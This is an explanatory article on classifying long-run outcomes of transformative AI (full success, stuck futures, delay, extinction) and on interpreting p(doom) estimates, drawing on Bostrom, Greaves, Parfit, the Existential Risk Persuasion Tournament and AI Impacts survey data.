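# Success, partial success, delay and extinction: sorting the long-run outcomes of transformative technology and estimating their probabilities

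## The four classes of outcome and the words used for them

A technology is transformative if it changes civilisation at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the main candidate today. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) defines transformative AI as machines that do every economically valuable task better than humans. The forecasts it collects for what happens after that range from "cornucopia", an economy of almost unlimited abundance, to human extinction. Philosophers, economists and forecasters have tried to sort these futures, estimate their probabilities and work out which differences between them matter most.

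Most of the outcomes these writers discuss fall into four classes: full success, partial success, delay and extinction. This is a working scheme that no publication sets out in exactly this form, but each class resembles ones that appear in the literature under other names. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, sorts futures into extinction, plateau, recurrent collapse and a "posthuman" era, a typology summarised in EA Forum's *Long-term future*.

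### Four kinds of future

Full success is a lasting future that realises most of the attainable value. Suppose engineers build AI systems that reliably promote human flourishing. People then cure the diseases of old age and, over many thousands of years, settle planets around other stars and live well there. Because the future must last, a splendid century that ends in a war nobody survives counts as extinction.

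Partial success is a future in which civilisation survives but permanently realises only a small part of that value. It is also called "stuck", which is arguably more accurate, since some futures in this class are miserable.

A civilisation can get stuck in two ways. First, its technology may stop far below technological maturity, Bostrom's term for capabilities close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) gives the example of a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level, after which advanced civilisation never returns. Second, technology may mature but be used badly by whoever controls it. Greaves's example is a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the whole world and keeps most future people in very poor conditions.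 In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make nearly the same distinction between irreversible collapse and "permanent human disempowerment", in which humanity permanently loses any real influence over where civilisation goes but may remain alive and prosperous.

Seed banks, archives and spare machine tools might help the survivors of a war rebuild, but they would do little against a world government with perfect surveillance. Sienicki and Sienicki judge disempowerment by whether people keep effective decision rights, can replace the systems they have delegated work to, and have institutions able to revise the arrangement. As long as these conditions hold, even heavy reliance on AI is not disempowerment.

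Some stuck futures are pleasant to live in. Nathan Barnard's post *Taboo P(doom)* describes one in which everyone born has a very good life, but humanity misses 99.99 percent of the value that a total utilitarian (someone who judges a future by its total welfare) thinks was available. Whether that world belongs in the same class as a global tyranny depends on one's ethics, and people who reject total utilitarianism may not want to call it a failure at all. The definitions also don't cover a future that realises a third of the attainable value, which is neither "most" of it nor "only a small part", so anyone assigning probabilities has to say where such futures go.

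Extinction is the end of humanity. A virus that killed every human being would clearly count, but other cases depend on what "humanity" covers. Sienicki and Sienicki mean every living member of *Homo sapiens*. Greaves argues that the species is the wrong thing to track if the concern is value overall, because our descendants might evolve into what biologists would call a different species without anything having gone wrong. Leaving Earth would be no loss either, if people lived equally well elsewhere. Greaves therefore settles on the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth, "premature" because physics will end all life eventually. If AI systems with good lives of their own replaced humanity, that would be extinction on the first definition but not on Greaves's, so a probability of extinction is hard to interpret unless its author says which definition it uses.

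Delay is a temporary state in which civilisation puts off the transition, or loses the means to attempt it, and can try again later. It can follow a collapse, as when a war destroys the chip factories and power grids and kills most people, and a rebuilt industrial society resumes work on AI several centuries later. It can also be chosen, for example through the global ban on advanced AI that the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want nations to enforce. Their treaty would have no end date, but Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long wait, which would make the ban a delay.

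### Why delay differs from the other three

A class of outcome is final if civilisation never leaves it. Full success, partial success and extinction are final by definition, and delay always ends in one of these three. A dark age that never ends, or a ban that nobody ever lifts, therefore counts as a stuck future from the start rather than as a delay.

A commenter on *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a forum post that charts one AI safety researcher's forecasts, imagines a 10 percent chance of permanent utopia and a 90 percent chance of a thousand years under a tyrant called Cyber-Caligula, "followed by rolling the dice again". The commenter thinks this is a good reason to slow down and improve the odds, but does not count it as irreversible failure, because the long-run future is still almost certainly utopian. After fifty rolls, the chance of at least one success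 is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 percent. The average wait for utopia is nine thousand years.

Delay can be nearly harmless or quite dangerous, depending on whether it leaves another chance at utopia. If every tyranny eventually ends and leaves that chance, reaching utopia at some point is nearly certain. If each tyranny instead has a 5 percent chance of ending in extinction, the probability of ever reaching utopia falls to about 69 percent.

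People living through one of these periods may not know which class they are in. Greaves gives the example of an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover that looks permanent. An observer shortly afterwards would naturally call it an existential catastrophe (extinction, or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential), but could be wrong, since the regime might fall. Whether the outcome is "stuck" or "delay" depends on whether the regime lasts, which no one can observe on the day of the takeover. A forecaster can handle this by splitting the probability between the two classes.

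Because delay resolves into something else, a table of final probabilities has no row for it. The forecaster must divide its share among the other three. For full success the rule is

P(eventual success) = s + d × q

where s is the probability of full success at the first attempt, d is the probability of delay, and q is the chance that full success comes in the end, given a delay. Any further delays along the way are already inside q. Take s = 0.30, d = 0.20 and q = 0.40, numbers chosen only for illustration:

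0.30 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.38

Of the 0.20 probability initially assigned to delay, 0.08 goes to full success. The forecaster has to estimate separately how the other 0.12 divides between partial success and extinction.

One easy mistake is to count delay as extinction, which sets q to zero and gives 0.30. This leaves out 0.08, about a fifth of the eventual success in the example. It also makes measures such as food stores and refuges look worthless, even if they always turned an extinction into a survivable collapse.

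The opposite mistake is to treat delay as harmless by assuming that the next attempt has the same odds as the first, including the same chance of another delay. Then q equals the overall probability of success, P, and solving P = s + d × P gives P = s / (1 − d) = 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. This is slightly below 0.38 because q = 0.40 assumed that the second attempt goes a little better than the first. That might be right for a chosen pause, if researchers use the time to make the technology safer. It is harder to believe after a collapse, because survivors may be fewer and may inherit ruined institutions and depleted mines.

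So q is better thought of as an average over different kinds of delay, which can deserve opposite attitudes. Suppose half of the 0.20 probability of delay is chosen pauses with a 0.60 chance of eventual success, and half is collapses with a 0.20 chance. The contribution is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.08, as before. If all of it were collapses, the total would drop to 0.34, and the fresh-start assumption would overstate the total by 0.035.

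The same number largely determines how much better a delay is than an extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and full success is worth 1, a delay is worth q, plus the value of the stuck futures that follow some delays and of life in the meantime. If q is 0.40 and we ignore those additions, moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to delay does two-fifths as much good as moving it from extinction to full success. Both additions can be negative. A permanent tyranny, for example, might be worse than no future at all.

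### Belief, time and value

All these probabilities are credences, meaning degrees of belief given the evidence rather than observed frequencies. Cosmos Institute's essay *Not Even Wrong* argues against such numbers and contrasts them with the work of John Graunt, who in 1662 used London parish records to show that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone could check Graunt's sums, but no such records exist for human extinction. The essay asks what outcome would show that a 30 percent credence in extinction was wrong, since if the world survives, the forecaster can reply that survival had a 70 percent chance.

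This is a fair warning against false precision but a less convincing reason to do without the numbers, because a government choosing between a ban and a launch weighs the possible outcomes whether or not it writes the weights down. Cosmos Institute recommends a portfolio of approaches and cheap, reversible measures, but calling a measure reversible already involves judging that it leads to delay and not to a stuck future. At a minimum, credences must be consistent with one another. This is a weak test, but it rules out a table that leaves a fifth of the probability in delay forever.

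A probability also needs a time horizon, the date by which the event must have happened. If a collapse in 2040 sets civilisation back three hundred years, a forecast that stops at 2100 records neither success nor failure. Estimating the probability of a final outcome requires a horizon long enough for delays to resolve, which may be far longer than any survey covers.

How bad a delay or an extinction is depends on whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, what matters is how an outcome affects people who exist now or will exist anyway. On the impersonal view, the good of possible future people matters too, whoever they turn out to be. Bostrom observes that the risk of individual death is prominent on the person-affecting view and existential risk on the impersonal one. A three-century delay is a small loss against millions of years, so on the impersonal view nearly everything depends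 on q. But nobody alive today is likely to see the end of such a delay, so on the person-affecting view a success that comes after it does little for them. Greaves notes that the enormous badness of extinction follows quite naturally from a view that sums all welfare, but that it is less clear how bad extinction would be on a person-affecting approach.

### What "p(doom)" counts

Much public discussion reduces all of this to one figure, p(doom), the probability that AI brings about "doom". According to an essay from Cosmos Institute, the term began as an inside joke in online rationalist circles in the late 2000s and became widely known after an open letter by AI researchers in 2023. The essay lists figures from 0 (the investor Marc Andreessen) to 95 percent or more (Yudkowsky). Some of that spread is real disagreement about AI, but some may come from people answering different questions,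 since the term has no fixed meaning.

Growiec and Prettner report that "doom" typically refers to human extinction within the 21st century. In Bostrom's simplest model, the bad event is the immediate death of everyone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, uses the word more broadly, generally to include extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation. Since some collapses are recoverable, this broader usage can include some outcomes that belong under delay. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a forum post, points out that many longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future, would count a world where AI is in charge and human welfare is rising fast as an existential catastrophe.

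The forecaster of the earlier example, with 0.30 on success at the first attempt and 0.20 on delay (half of it collapse), could truthfully report any of these:

| What "doom" covers | p(doom) |
|---|---|
| Extinction or a stuck future at the first attempt | 0.50 |
| The same, plus every recoverable collapse | 0.60 |
| Every final outcome except full success | 0.62 |

If "doom" means only extinction, a forecaster with the same beliefs could give an answer far lower than any of them.

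People who give a p(doom) may also have different dates and conditions in mind. *Stop talking about p(doom)* distinguishes the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that we die soon after superintelligence arrives, if it does. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of arriving this century, and a 20 percent chance of killing everyone if it does, could answer 20 percent with that condition or 10 percent without it. A commenter under *Taboo P(doom)* points out that "the probability that we're doomed" can also mean the probability that a bad outcome is already inevitable. That is a stronger claim than saying the outcome will happen, and it fits poorly with arguing for a ban, which assumes the outcome can still be prevented.

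## Bostrom's four kinds of existential catastrophe

Nick Bostrom gives the most influential account of what belongs under "doom" besides extinction. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) divides existential catastrophes into human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. The classes differ in what happens to humanity, defined as intelligent life that began on Earth, before or after technological maturity.

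Human extinction here means that humanity dies out before it matures. Bostrom calls a civilisation an "existential success" if it matures, realises a reasonably large part of its potential and perishes only when the universe runs down.

In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, though Bostrom thinks anyone who predicts this has to explain why the survivors wouldn't rebuild. They might lack a resource the disaster destroyed, or tiny groups might have a way to wreck civilisation that can't be unlearned. Progress might instead level off, perhaps somewhat above today's technology but far below maturity. Civilisation might also collapse and rebuild repeatedly.

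A flawed realisation is a mature civilisation that achieves only a small part of the value it could have had, and nobody can feasibly fix this. Bostrom calls it "unconsummated" if the civilisation never puts its technology to good use. For example, if machines that are not conscious replaced biological people, the economy could be immensely productive with nobody there to enjoy it. An "ephemeral" realisation starts well, but its initial arrangements doom it to get worse. Humanity might split into rival factions just as it matures, lose its last chance to coordinate, and use up its resources in a race to colonise space.

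Subsequent ruination occurs if humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects and then loses them. Bostrom includes it mostly for completeness, since people today can do nothing about it except help humanity reach maturity with good prospects. It may also be unlikely, because a humanity spread across many planets would survive a disaster on any one of them, and few dangerous technologies would be left to discover. The main threat might be hostile aliens.

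| Bostrom's class (2013) | Form | Place in the four-class scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | | Extinction |
| Permanent stagnation | Unrecovered collapse | Partial success (stuck) |
| | Plateauing | Partial success (stuck) |
| | Recurrent collapse | Repeated delay, then extinction |
| Flawed realisation | Unconsummated | Usually stuck |
| | Ephemeral | Usually stuck |
| Subsequent ruination | | Stuck or extinction |

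Recurrent collapse is hard to classify because its cycles go on for a very long time but, as Bostrom explains in a footnote, end in human extinction. A forecaster who counts only final outcomes should therefore count it as extinction. The unconscious machines are also hard to classify, because Bostrom would count humanity as surviving through any intelligent successors that originated on Earth, while Greaves's definition requires them to be sentient. Subsequent ruination can leave humanity stuck or extinct. Full success has to last, so a forecaster's probability of success should already exclude ruination.

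Delay is not on the list, because a collapse from which people recover is not an existential catastrophe. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) calls such a collapse "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but allows that, morally, we should perhaps regard both recoverable collapses and existential catastrophes as unimaginably bad.

### The earlier versions

The 2013 list replaced one from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which sorted catastrophes into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, after T. S. Eliot's line about how the world ends. A bang is a relatively sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life goes on but never develops into "posthumanity", a society of technologically enhanced beings with far greater intellects and longer lives. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but achieves only a very narrow range of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper,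 posthumanity arrives but gradually loses what we value.

Bostrom first classed a global tyranny as a crunch if it froze technology early, and as a shriek if it reached posthumanity but then allowed only a few of the good things that were possible. The later version keeps this distinction but moves the threshold from posthumanity to technological maturity. Maturity depends on capability, so a civilisation that could quickly build the relevant technologies counts as mature even if it hasn't built them. Bostrom also split up the whimpers. He moved the slow erosion of values by evolutionary competition to ephemeral realisation, because the flaw is present from the start, and conquest by aliens to subsequent ruination.

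The 2002 paper also raises the possibility that delay alone could be an existential catastrophe. If much of what makes a posthuman world desirable is that people alive today get to live in it, then a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a shriek, unless medicine or the freezing of bodies had allowed most of them to live to see it. Bostrom doesn't settle whether this person-affecting standard is correct. The same delay counts for very little in the 2013 paper.

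The 2009 typology of extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity instead sorts all futures, good ones included, by their level of technology over time. Its "posthumanity" category covers both a flourishing civilisation and a technologically advanced tyranny, so a forecaster could assign probabilities to all four categories without estimating how likely a good future is.

### Why a middling level of technology may not last

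Plateauing and recurrent collapse both require technology to stay permanently above the level required for survival but below maturity. Bostrom argues that this band is narrow and that humanity is less likely to remain inside it over longer periods. Each period carries some chance of a breakout, either up to maturity or down to a lasting collapse and perhaps extinction. He adds that the pattern will end with probability one unless the chance of a breakout falls to zero fast enough.

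How fast is that? Let p₁ be the chance of a breakout in the first period, p₂ the chance in the second if none has happened yet, and so on. The chance of still being inside the band after n periods is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If the pattern has a constant 1 percent chance of ending each century, its probability of lasting 100,000 years is about 1 in 23,000. Even if that chance falls over time, the pattern may still be certain to end. If the chances in successive centuries are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability of lasting n centuries is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks to zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, that probability never drops below one half, and the pattern has an even chance of lasting forever.

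Recurrent collapse does badly on this test. It needs a cause that is strong enough to bring down global civilisation every time, too weak to kill everyone, and unaffected by any attempt to learn from earlier collapses. The cycle ends if humanity goes extinct or if one civilisation escapes the pattern for good.

Bostrom suggests that a stable world government could use constant surveillance and drugs that alter people's motives to make itself impossible to overthrow, and grants that a plateau therefore has more staying power than a cycle. But a lasting plateau would be hard to achieve. Enough people would have to turn against new technology to ban it, and the ban would have to reach every country and underground laboratory and hold for tens of thousands of years or more. Bostrom adds that the means of control might change life so much that the result would count as posthuman. This seems to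 me mostly a point about labels, since calling a regime that rules by mind control posthuman would not make it any less permanent.

So the breakout argument is strong against cycles and weaker against a competent tyranny. A tyranny that banned the means of leaving Earth would still end eventually, because the warming Sun will make the planet uninhabitable in perhaps a billion years. It would belong under "stuck" anyway, since the regime would cause more of the loss than the Sun would.

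A worldwide ban meant to delay a technology needs monitoring, and the tools used to enforce the ban could also make it hard to end. Bostrom warns that coordination strong enough to monitor everyone would carry its own risk of permanent stagnation or repression.

### Parfit's comparison and the maxipok rule

Bostrom's case for caring so much about these outcomes draws on a thought experiment that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. He believed that most people hold the opposite view.

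The comparison depends on what the surviving 1 percent can do. On the earlier scale from 0 (extinction) to 1 (full success), and leaving out the deaths themselves and the value of stuck futures, let P be the chance of eventual success under peace and q the chance after a war that kills 99 percent. The difference between peace and the war is then P − q, and the difference between the war and extinction is q. Parfit's ordering is right if q is more than half of P. With P at 0.38, as in the earlier example, and q at 0.20, the differences are 0.18 and 0.20. The second is "very much greater" only if the war leaves the long-run odds of success nearly intact, so Parfit's conclusion rests partly on an empirical assumption about recovery.

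Bostrom calculates that a billion people living on Earth for a billion years would make at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length, so cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. He uses such calculations to derive a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Bostrom argues that because some risk of extinction is always present, a follower of maximin would assume that extinction was coming and start partying.

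Maxipok sorts futures into two groups. Extinction, a plateau and a wasted mature civilisation are "not OK", and everything else is OK. This makes policies easy to compare, but it ignores differences within each group. A flawed realisation achieves only a small part of the attainable value, so a future that achieves a third of it is probably OK and ranks equal to a future close to the best possible. Critics who think the value of good futures varies widely reject the rule for this reason.

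Someone following maxipok judges a delay by the chance of an OK outcome afterwards and gives little weight to how long the delay lasts. Bostrom describes even several million years as "brief", because a newly mature civilisation would need billions of years to reach 1 percent of the resources it could eventually use.

### Futures as curves and paths

In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) plot the future as a curve of some measure of civilisation, such as population, over time. They distinguish four kinds of trajectory. Civilisation may stay broadly as it is (status quo), suffer serious harm (catastrophe), change course through radical new technology (technological transformation) or spread into space (astronomical). The kinds overlap, since a breakthrough in AI could lead to catastrophe or to expansion into space. Like Bostrom, Baum and colleagues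 doubt that the status quo can last.

Their catastrophe class is wider than Bostrom's. It includes extinction, survivors who never regain industry, and survivors who rebuild everything, so a "catastrophe" curve may belong under extinction, stuck or delay. They think survivors are far from assured of recovering industry, and therefore conclude that extinction risks may not be categorically more important than large disasters that leave survivors.

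The curves also help show how much a civilisation loses through delay. Suppose one civilisation doubles in size every period and another does the same but starts n periods later. The late starter catches up if growth stops at a fixed size, say when every habitable planet is full. But if growth stops at a fixed date, perhaps because the expansion of the universe has carried the remaining galaxies out of reach, the late starter stays smaller by a factor of 2ⁿ, which is about a thousand for a delay of ten periods.

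That penalty depends heavily on exponential growth, which Baum and colleagues give a geometric reason to doubt. A civilisation spreading at a fixed top speed fills a sphere, so its size grows at most with the cube of time. If the expansion lasts a billion years, starting three centuries late reduces the final size by less than a millionth. In that case, nearly all the harm of a collapse would come from the chance that recovery fails.

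In a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Shovelain and Kristoffersson propose a way to turn pictures of long-run outcomes into probabilities. They treat the state of the world as a point whose coordinates are its distances from final outcomes. In their example, the two coordinates are the distance from an unfriendly AI that causes catastrophe and the distance from a friendly AI that makes the future safe. As technology advances, the point traces a path, which stops when either distance falls below zero. Nobody knows exactly where the world is or how it will move, so they start with a spread of possible positions and repeatedly apply a transition matrix, a table of the chances of moving from each state to every other in one step. The probability of an outcome depends on how many paths reach it.

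A small version with delay added shows how this works. Take the earlier odds for a single attempt, 0.30 for full success and 0.20 for delay. In each century of delay there is an 8 percent chance of a new attempt and a 2 percent chance of extinction; otherwise the delay continues. Four delays in five then lead to a new attempt, so the overall chance of success P satisfies

P = 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.80 × P

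which gives P ≈ 0.357. Of 1,000 paths, about 357 reach full success. The value of q is 0.80 × 0.357, or about 0.29. Halving both the 8 percent and the 2 percent would double the average delay from ten centuries to twenty and leave q unchanged. What counts is the ratio between the two ways out, which the breakout argument doesn't supply.

Shovelain and Kristoffersson don't supply it either. They don't settle what distance should measure (candidates include working hours, bits of information and calendar time), and they say the model won't be very useful unless someone calibrates it. It may still help people find out where they disagree. For example, two researchers might expect a safety programme to bend the path by the same amount, but one of them might think unfriendly AI is so close that the path would bend too late.

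### Disputes over what counts

Bostrom points out that an observer could establish extinction or stagnation from facts alone, but that the other two of his four 2013 classes, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination, require a judgement about value. He adds that many useful concepts, such as "democracy", are partly evaluative, and that some cases are clear anyway. For example, hardly anyone would defend a future in which a few people live miserably off a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology goes unused.

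Greaves doubts that a purely descriptive definition would be better, and locates a different problem in the word "potential", which Bostrom's definition relies on. Imagine a global dictatorship that has a 1 percent chance of being overthrown. If humanity's potential is the best future still possible, the dictatorship has destroyed none of it, yet it looks like an existential catastrophe. Greaves concludes that "potential" is best understood as expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if

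E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

where V is the value of the future, X is immediate and painless extinction, and α is a large fraction. Greaves mentions 90 percent and 50 percent as reasonable choices.

"If C" refers to what C would cause, not what it would reveal. Suppose people hope to overthrow a dictatorship that, unknown to them, AI has already made permanent. Learning the truth would destroy their expectations, but the catastrophe had already happened at the takeover.

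This test blurs Bostrom's line between existential catastrophes and recoverable setbacks. For the forecaster who puts the probability of eventual success at 0.38, a collapse that lowers it to 0.20 is 47 percent as bad as extinction, just under the lower threshold. A collapse that lowers it to 0.15 is 61 percent as bad and qualifies, even though civilisation may well recover. This is an improvement for comparing delay with extinction, because a bad enough delay is now counted.

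In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that the whole list assumes transhumanism (the view that exploring posthuman ways of living has value), total utilitarianism and strong longtermism (which puts the far future first in at least some major choices). Few people hold all three views. In one survey the paper cites, only 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism. Their most telling example is a humanity that lives sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definitions class this as an existential catastrophe, just like humanity dying in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp propose studying extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society, and giving the public more say in which risks are worth taking.

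The example works because plateauing is one of the descriptive classes. Anyone can check whether technology has stopped advancing, but calling the result a catastrophe is a value judgement. Bostrom does offer support that doesn't depend on utilitarianism. For instance, the philosopher Robert Adams thinks we owe loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project, and people may also have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them. But these are better reasons to prevent extinction than to escape a just and peaceful plateau, which might serve Adams's project well.

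Bostrom's argument from moral uncertainty is a stronger reply. If we don't yet know what the best futures look like, we should keep the ability to find out and change direction. A society that chooses to stay on a plateau but could leave has kept that ability, whereas one under an unbreakable regime has lost it. Bostrom's definition of stagnation doesn't distinguish between them, since it depends only on whether humanity ever matures. Forecasters can answer much of Cremer and Kemp's objection by reporting pleasant plateaus separately.

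### Futures worse than extinction

The 2013 typology also has no separate class for futures that are worse than no future. Bostrom notes in a footnote that one could extend the severity scale to "hellish", but does not explore the possibility. Baum and colleagues go a little further and suggest two ways such a future could arise. A small group that controls a transformative technology might enslave everyone else, or an AI meant to improve people's experience might worsen it because human psychology is hard to specify. Baum and colleagues draw these futures as upside-down growth curves, in which spreading into space multiplies the harm.

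Greaves considers a related case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people, tortures them all, and dies, and life then returns to normal. The loss of value could match that of extinction, but humanity's later prospects would be unchanged. Greaves thinks that, because the case is unrealistic, one might exclude it by requiring the loss to be permanent. That requirement would not exclude a permanent hell.

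Following maxipok can lower expected value when some outcomes are worse than extinction. Suppose a policy lowers the probability of extinction by two percentage points, raises the probability of a permanent hell by one, and raises the probability of an OK outcome by one. A follower of maxipok would adopt it because it makes an OK outcome more likely. But if an OK outcome is worth 1, extinction 0 and the hell −5, the policy changes expected value by 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

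The same arithmetic applies to delay. If a collapse leaves a 0.20 chance of full success and a 0.05 chance of that hell, with everything else worth nothing, the collapse is worth 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05, slightly less than extinction. A forecaster who puts every stuck future, from the comfortable plateau to the torture state, in one row cannot detect this.

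## Surveys and forecasting tournaments on extinction and other outcomes

Most published estimates are coarser still. They give a probability for extinction, or for extinction together with the worst stuck futures, and do not distinguish among the other outcomes. The two main collections of estimates come from a forecasting tournament and a survey of AI researchers.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

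The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. About half of the 169 participants came from each group.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate online teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and finally the merged teams read one another's forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts after each discussion, and typically spent dozens of hours on the work.

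Forecasters could not collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, and 2100 is too far off to motivate most people. The organisers therefore offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. On some questions they also rewarded participants for predicting their peers' forecasts. This gives people a reason to think hard about distant questions, but the peer forecasts they are rewarded for predicting may be wrong. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a forum post, adds that the design encouraged participants to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

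A "catastrophe" in the tournament meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. "Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. The tournament's report, by Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023), gives these final medians for the probability of each by 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
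|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

Both definitions depend only on the number of people, so a permanent tyranny that kept everyone alive would count as neither. The extinction questions cover the extinction class, the end of the human species, except that an outcome with 4,000 survivors who later rebuilt civilisation would also count as extinction. The catastrophe questions combine extinction with disasters that leave survivors.

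Some of those disasters would be delays. Subtracting the median estimate for extinction from the median for catastrophe gives a rough probability of survivable catastrophe, about 8 percent for superforecasters and 14 percent for experts. These aren't probabilities of delay, because they include catastrophes that might not stop work on AI, such as a pandemic that killed one person in eight, and leave out delays that kill nobody, such as a worldwide ban on AI.

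The two groups disagree more about extinction than about catastrophe. Experts gave a catastrophe of some kind about twice the probability that superforecasters did, but gave extinction six times the probability. For engineered pathogens, the ratio is about 4 for catastrophe and 100 for extinction. For a milder event, an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1 percent of people, Clancy reports medians of 10.25 percent for experts and 4 percent for superforecasters, a ratio of 2.6. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how often a disaster that kills many people would go on to kill nearly all of them.

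According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament was designed in the hope that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would together produce agreement. But after months of discussion, the experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

The institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI, and published the results in 2024. After weeks of discussion, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. But when the question covered a thousand years and a broader range of very bad outcomes, the worried group's median was 40 percent and the sceptics' was 30 percent. So at least some of the disagreement was about timing and which outcomes to count.

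### How the tournament's short-range forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes on 38 of the 172 questions. Participants underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more than experts did. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent.

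Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat the very simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat extending the trend either.

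The institute sorted participants by their accuracy on the resolved questions and found almost no relation to their views on long-term risk, so these results don't help us decide whose extinction forecasts to believe. The misses on AI weaken any low estimate that assumes slow progress, but a superforecaster could have expected fast progress and still thought extinction unlikely. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent.

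### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, put its questions to people who build AI. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, contacted researchers who had published the year before in six leading venues. Of those they reached, 2,778 replied, or 15 percent. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then divided 100 percent among five descriptions of its long-run effect on humanity. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the answers of the 2,704 people who did so:

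| Long-run effect | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as people flourishing far more than today | 10% | 23% |
| Good overall | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad overall | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as the extinction of humanity | 5% | 9% |

The means add up to 100 percent, but the medians add up to only 75, because each median is the middle answer for one outcome and no single respondent need have given all five. The means are therefore a better starting point for a complete set of probabilities, though a minority with extreme views can move them a long way. The median for "extremely good" was 10 percent, for example, but the mean was more than twice as high.

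These averages also don't show how widely most individuals spread their probabilities across outcomes. Grace and colleagues found that 64 percent of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad one.

The five rows don match the four classes, because respondents judged how good AI's effect would be rather than how much of the attainable value the future would realise. "Extremely good" might mean full success or a pleasant future that wastes nearly everything humanity could have achieved. The three middle rows could cover many kinds of stuck future, and "extremely bad" could include permanent tyranny as well as extinction.

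AI Impacts also asked each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This outcome combines extinction with part of the stuck class in the four-class scheme.

| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
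| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

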